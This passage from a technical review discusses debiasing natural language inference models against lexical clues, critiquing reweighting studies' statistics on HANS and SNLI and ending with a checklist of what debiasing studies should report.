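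The gains are larger on HANS, where the hypothesis consists of words from the premise. Clark and colleagues used a biased model based on word overlap, and BERT's average accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.2% with reweighting and 67.9% with product of experts. Accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about a point. Individual runs with reweighting scored from 62.5% to 74.5% on HANS, but the average gain from reweighting over eight runs is about 4.5 standard errors, so it is almost certainly real.

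Reducing one bias doesn't necessarily reduce another. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against clues in MultiNLI's hypotheses, its HANS score went from 61.9% to between 60.4% and 60.6%, a change within the normal variation between runs. Liu and colleagues found that reweighting against clues from sentence length lowered BERT-base's HANS score from 63.8% to 56.9%. This drop could be partly chance, since each figure is the median of only three runs.

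A stronger model can help more than debiasing. In the same study, RoBERTa-large with ordinary training on MultiNLI scored 80.0% on both HANS and SNLI's hard items. The best debiased version of BERT-base scored 72.5% on HANS and 72.6% on the hard items.

### Two recent studies that reweight

Phan describes the method in *The Challenge of Debiasing NLI Models* as product of experts, but it multiplies each item's loss by a weight:

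weight = 1 − α × (highest probability in b)

This formula uses the biased model's highest probability even when it belongs to a wrong label, so an item with a misleading clue loses as much weight as an item with a helpful one, as the last row of the table of pushes shows. The misleading items are the ones that could train the main model not to rely on the clue.

| α | Accuracy | C→N errors |
|---|---|---|
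| 0 (ordinary training) | 89.69% | 231 |
| 0.3 | 88.99% | 243 |
| 0.5 | 89.09% | 240 |
| 0.9 | 88.70% | 273 |

Phan treats the rise from 231 to 240 C→N errors at α = 0.5 as a sign that debiasing failed. The standard error of that difference could be as large as 22, so nine extra errors from one run are not evidence of failure. The rise of 42 at α = 0.9 is a little under two standard errors and might be real.

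The drop in total accuracy is clearer. At α = 0.5 the model got 227 items wrong that the ordinary model had got right. Total errors rose by 59, so it must have corrected 168 others. That split is about three standard errors from even, but two ordinary training runs can differ by a similar amount, as those of Phan and Aluguvelly did. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the reweighting.

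The experiment has two deeper problems. First, the weights came from Phan's hypothesis-only model, whose 89.40% accuracy suggests that it had access to the premises, since Román Jaimes got 61.6% with the same encoder. If it did, the weights measured how easy an item was for a full model rather than how strong its clues were. Second, the evaluation used only SNLI's ordinary development set, where clues help. We would expect a successful debiasing method to lose some accuracy there, so the loss doesn't show that the method failed.

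Mathew (April 2026) also uses the name product of experts for a reweighting formula:

weight = 1 / (highest probability in b)^1.5

The paper then divides the weights by their average. Like Phan's formula, this gives helpful and misleading clues the same weight. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.10%, compared with 89.30% for ordinary training. The difference is about 20 items and could easily be chance. Agreement with the biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%, which Mathew interprets as reduced reliance on clues.

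That would be encouraging, but the paper gives two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. The model used in this comparison can't have had the higher accuracy. If one model is right on 57.7% of the items and the other on 89.1%, both must be right on at least 46.8%, so they can't agree on only 45.0%. The lower accuracy is possible, but a hypothesis-only model that scores 45.8% has missed many of SNLI's clues, so low agreement with it is weak evidence about whether the main model uses the missed clues.

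The paper's example weights also don't match its formula. It reports a weight of 2.74 for an item on which the biased model was 38% confident and 0.27 for one at 91%, a ratio of about 10, but the formula gives a ratio of 3.7, whatever the average. The abstract says that an ablation (a comparison of different settings) found 1.5 to be the best exponent, but the caption of the corresponding graph calls it "simulated". The paper therefore provides no experimental support for choosing 1.5.

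On a test of 150 items with negation and high word overlap, the debiased model scores higher, 82.7% to 78.9%. The difference is about six items, which is too few to establish an improvement.

### Whether confident items are worth keeping

Phan argues that a hypothesis-only model is often confident because of legitimate signals such as negation, so giving those items less weight discards useful training. The experiment doesn't establish this, but the objection is reasonable. Clark and colleagues similarly object that the main model learns little from items the biased model already solves, which in effect shrinks the training set. They would prefer a method that made the main model solve those items another way, which neither objective does.

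InferSent's 18-point loss on easy items suggests that reducing the bias can seriously harm a model's performance. Most of those items can be solved from the premise, so a model that had simply replaced lexical clues with inference should have lost much less. BERT lost only 1 to 3 points, perhaps because it had already learned much of what it needed in pre-training.

The problem is worst for clues without exceptions, such as "nobody is" in SNLI's training data. A good hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a probability of nearly 100% on such items, so the main model learns almost nothing from them under either objective. The data also contain no counterexamples to give more weight to, so these have to come from new data, such as a premise about an empty street that makes a "nobody is" hypothesis true. Changing the objective therefore suits clues that have some exceptions, but editing premises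 can also deal with those that have none.

### The clue can stay inside the model

A debiased model may still represent the clue internally. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that receive only a model's internal numbers for an item. One probe predicted whether all the words in the hypothesis were in the premise, and another predicted whether the hypothesis contained a negative word. The paper measured how much each probe's predictions helped to compress the list of correct answers. A higher compression ratio means that the information is easier to extract.

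For word overlap in models trained on MultiNLI, the ratio was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. The debiased models were still better at rejecting false hypotheses with high overlap. On SNLI the pattern was weaker, and two debiased models had lower ratios than the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

Debiasing may still have worked, because a model may need to detect high overlap in order to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that easier extraction isn't necessarily bad. A probe therefore can't replace a test of the model's answers. Those tests may be worth repeating if anyone trains the debiased model further, because the clue is still available to it.

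### What to report

A study that claims to have reduced lexical bias should include the following:

1. The biased model's accuracy, with a check that it received only the hypothesis. On SNLI, most published scores are between about 62% and 72%.
2. Accuracy on standard, easy and hard items, for the debiased model and for an ordinary one trained the same way. A gain on hard items with an equal loss on easy ones may only mean that the model now leans against the clues.
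3. Accuracy on altered items, including pairs in which the hypothesis stays the same and the label changes. People should check the labels, and the items should come from a different source than any edited training data.
4. A confusion matrix for each test set, with the number of times the model used each label. Fewer C→N errors are no improvement if N→C errors rise by as much.
5. The average and spread over at least five runs of each method. With a spread like that of Clark and colleagues' reweighted models on HANS, a single run could show almost no gain or twice the real one.
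6. How the researchers chose the strength of the debiasing. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got 69.3% on HANS with their default setting and 72.0% with the one that did best on HANS itself, so choosing on the test set added almost 3 points.
7. A test for a bias that nobody targeted. After debiasing against words in the hypothesis, this could be HANS for word overlap. For a model meant for fact-checking, it should include evidence unrelated to the claim, where the right answer is neutral.
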